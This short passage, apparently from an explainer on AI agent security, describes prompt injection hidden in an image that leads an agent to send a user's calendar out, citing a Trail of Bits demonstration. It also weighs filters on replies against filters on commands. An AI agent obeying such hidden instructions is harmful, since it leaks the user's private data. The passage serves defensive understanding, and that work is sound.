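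Prompt injection in an image can also cause harm by making an agent take an action, as in Trail of Bits' demonstration of calendar theft. A filter that checks only the agent's reply might miss the attack, and one that checks its commands would still have to determine whether the user wanted the calendar sent.
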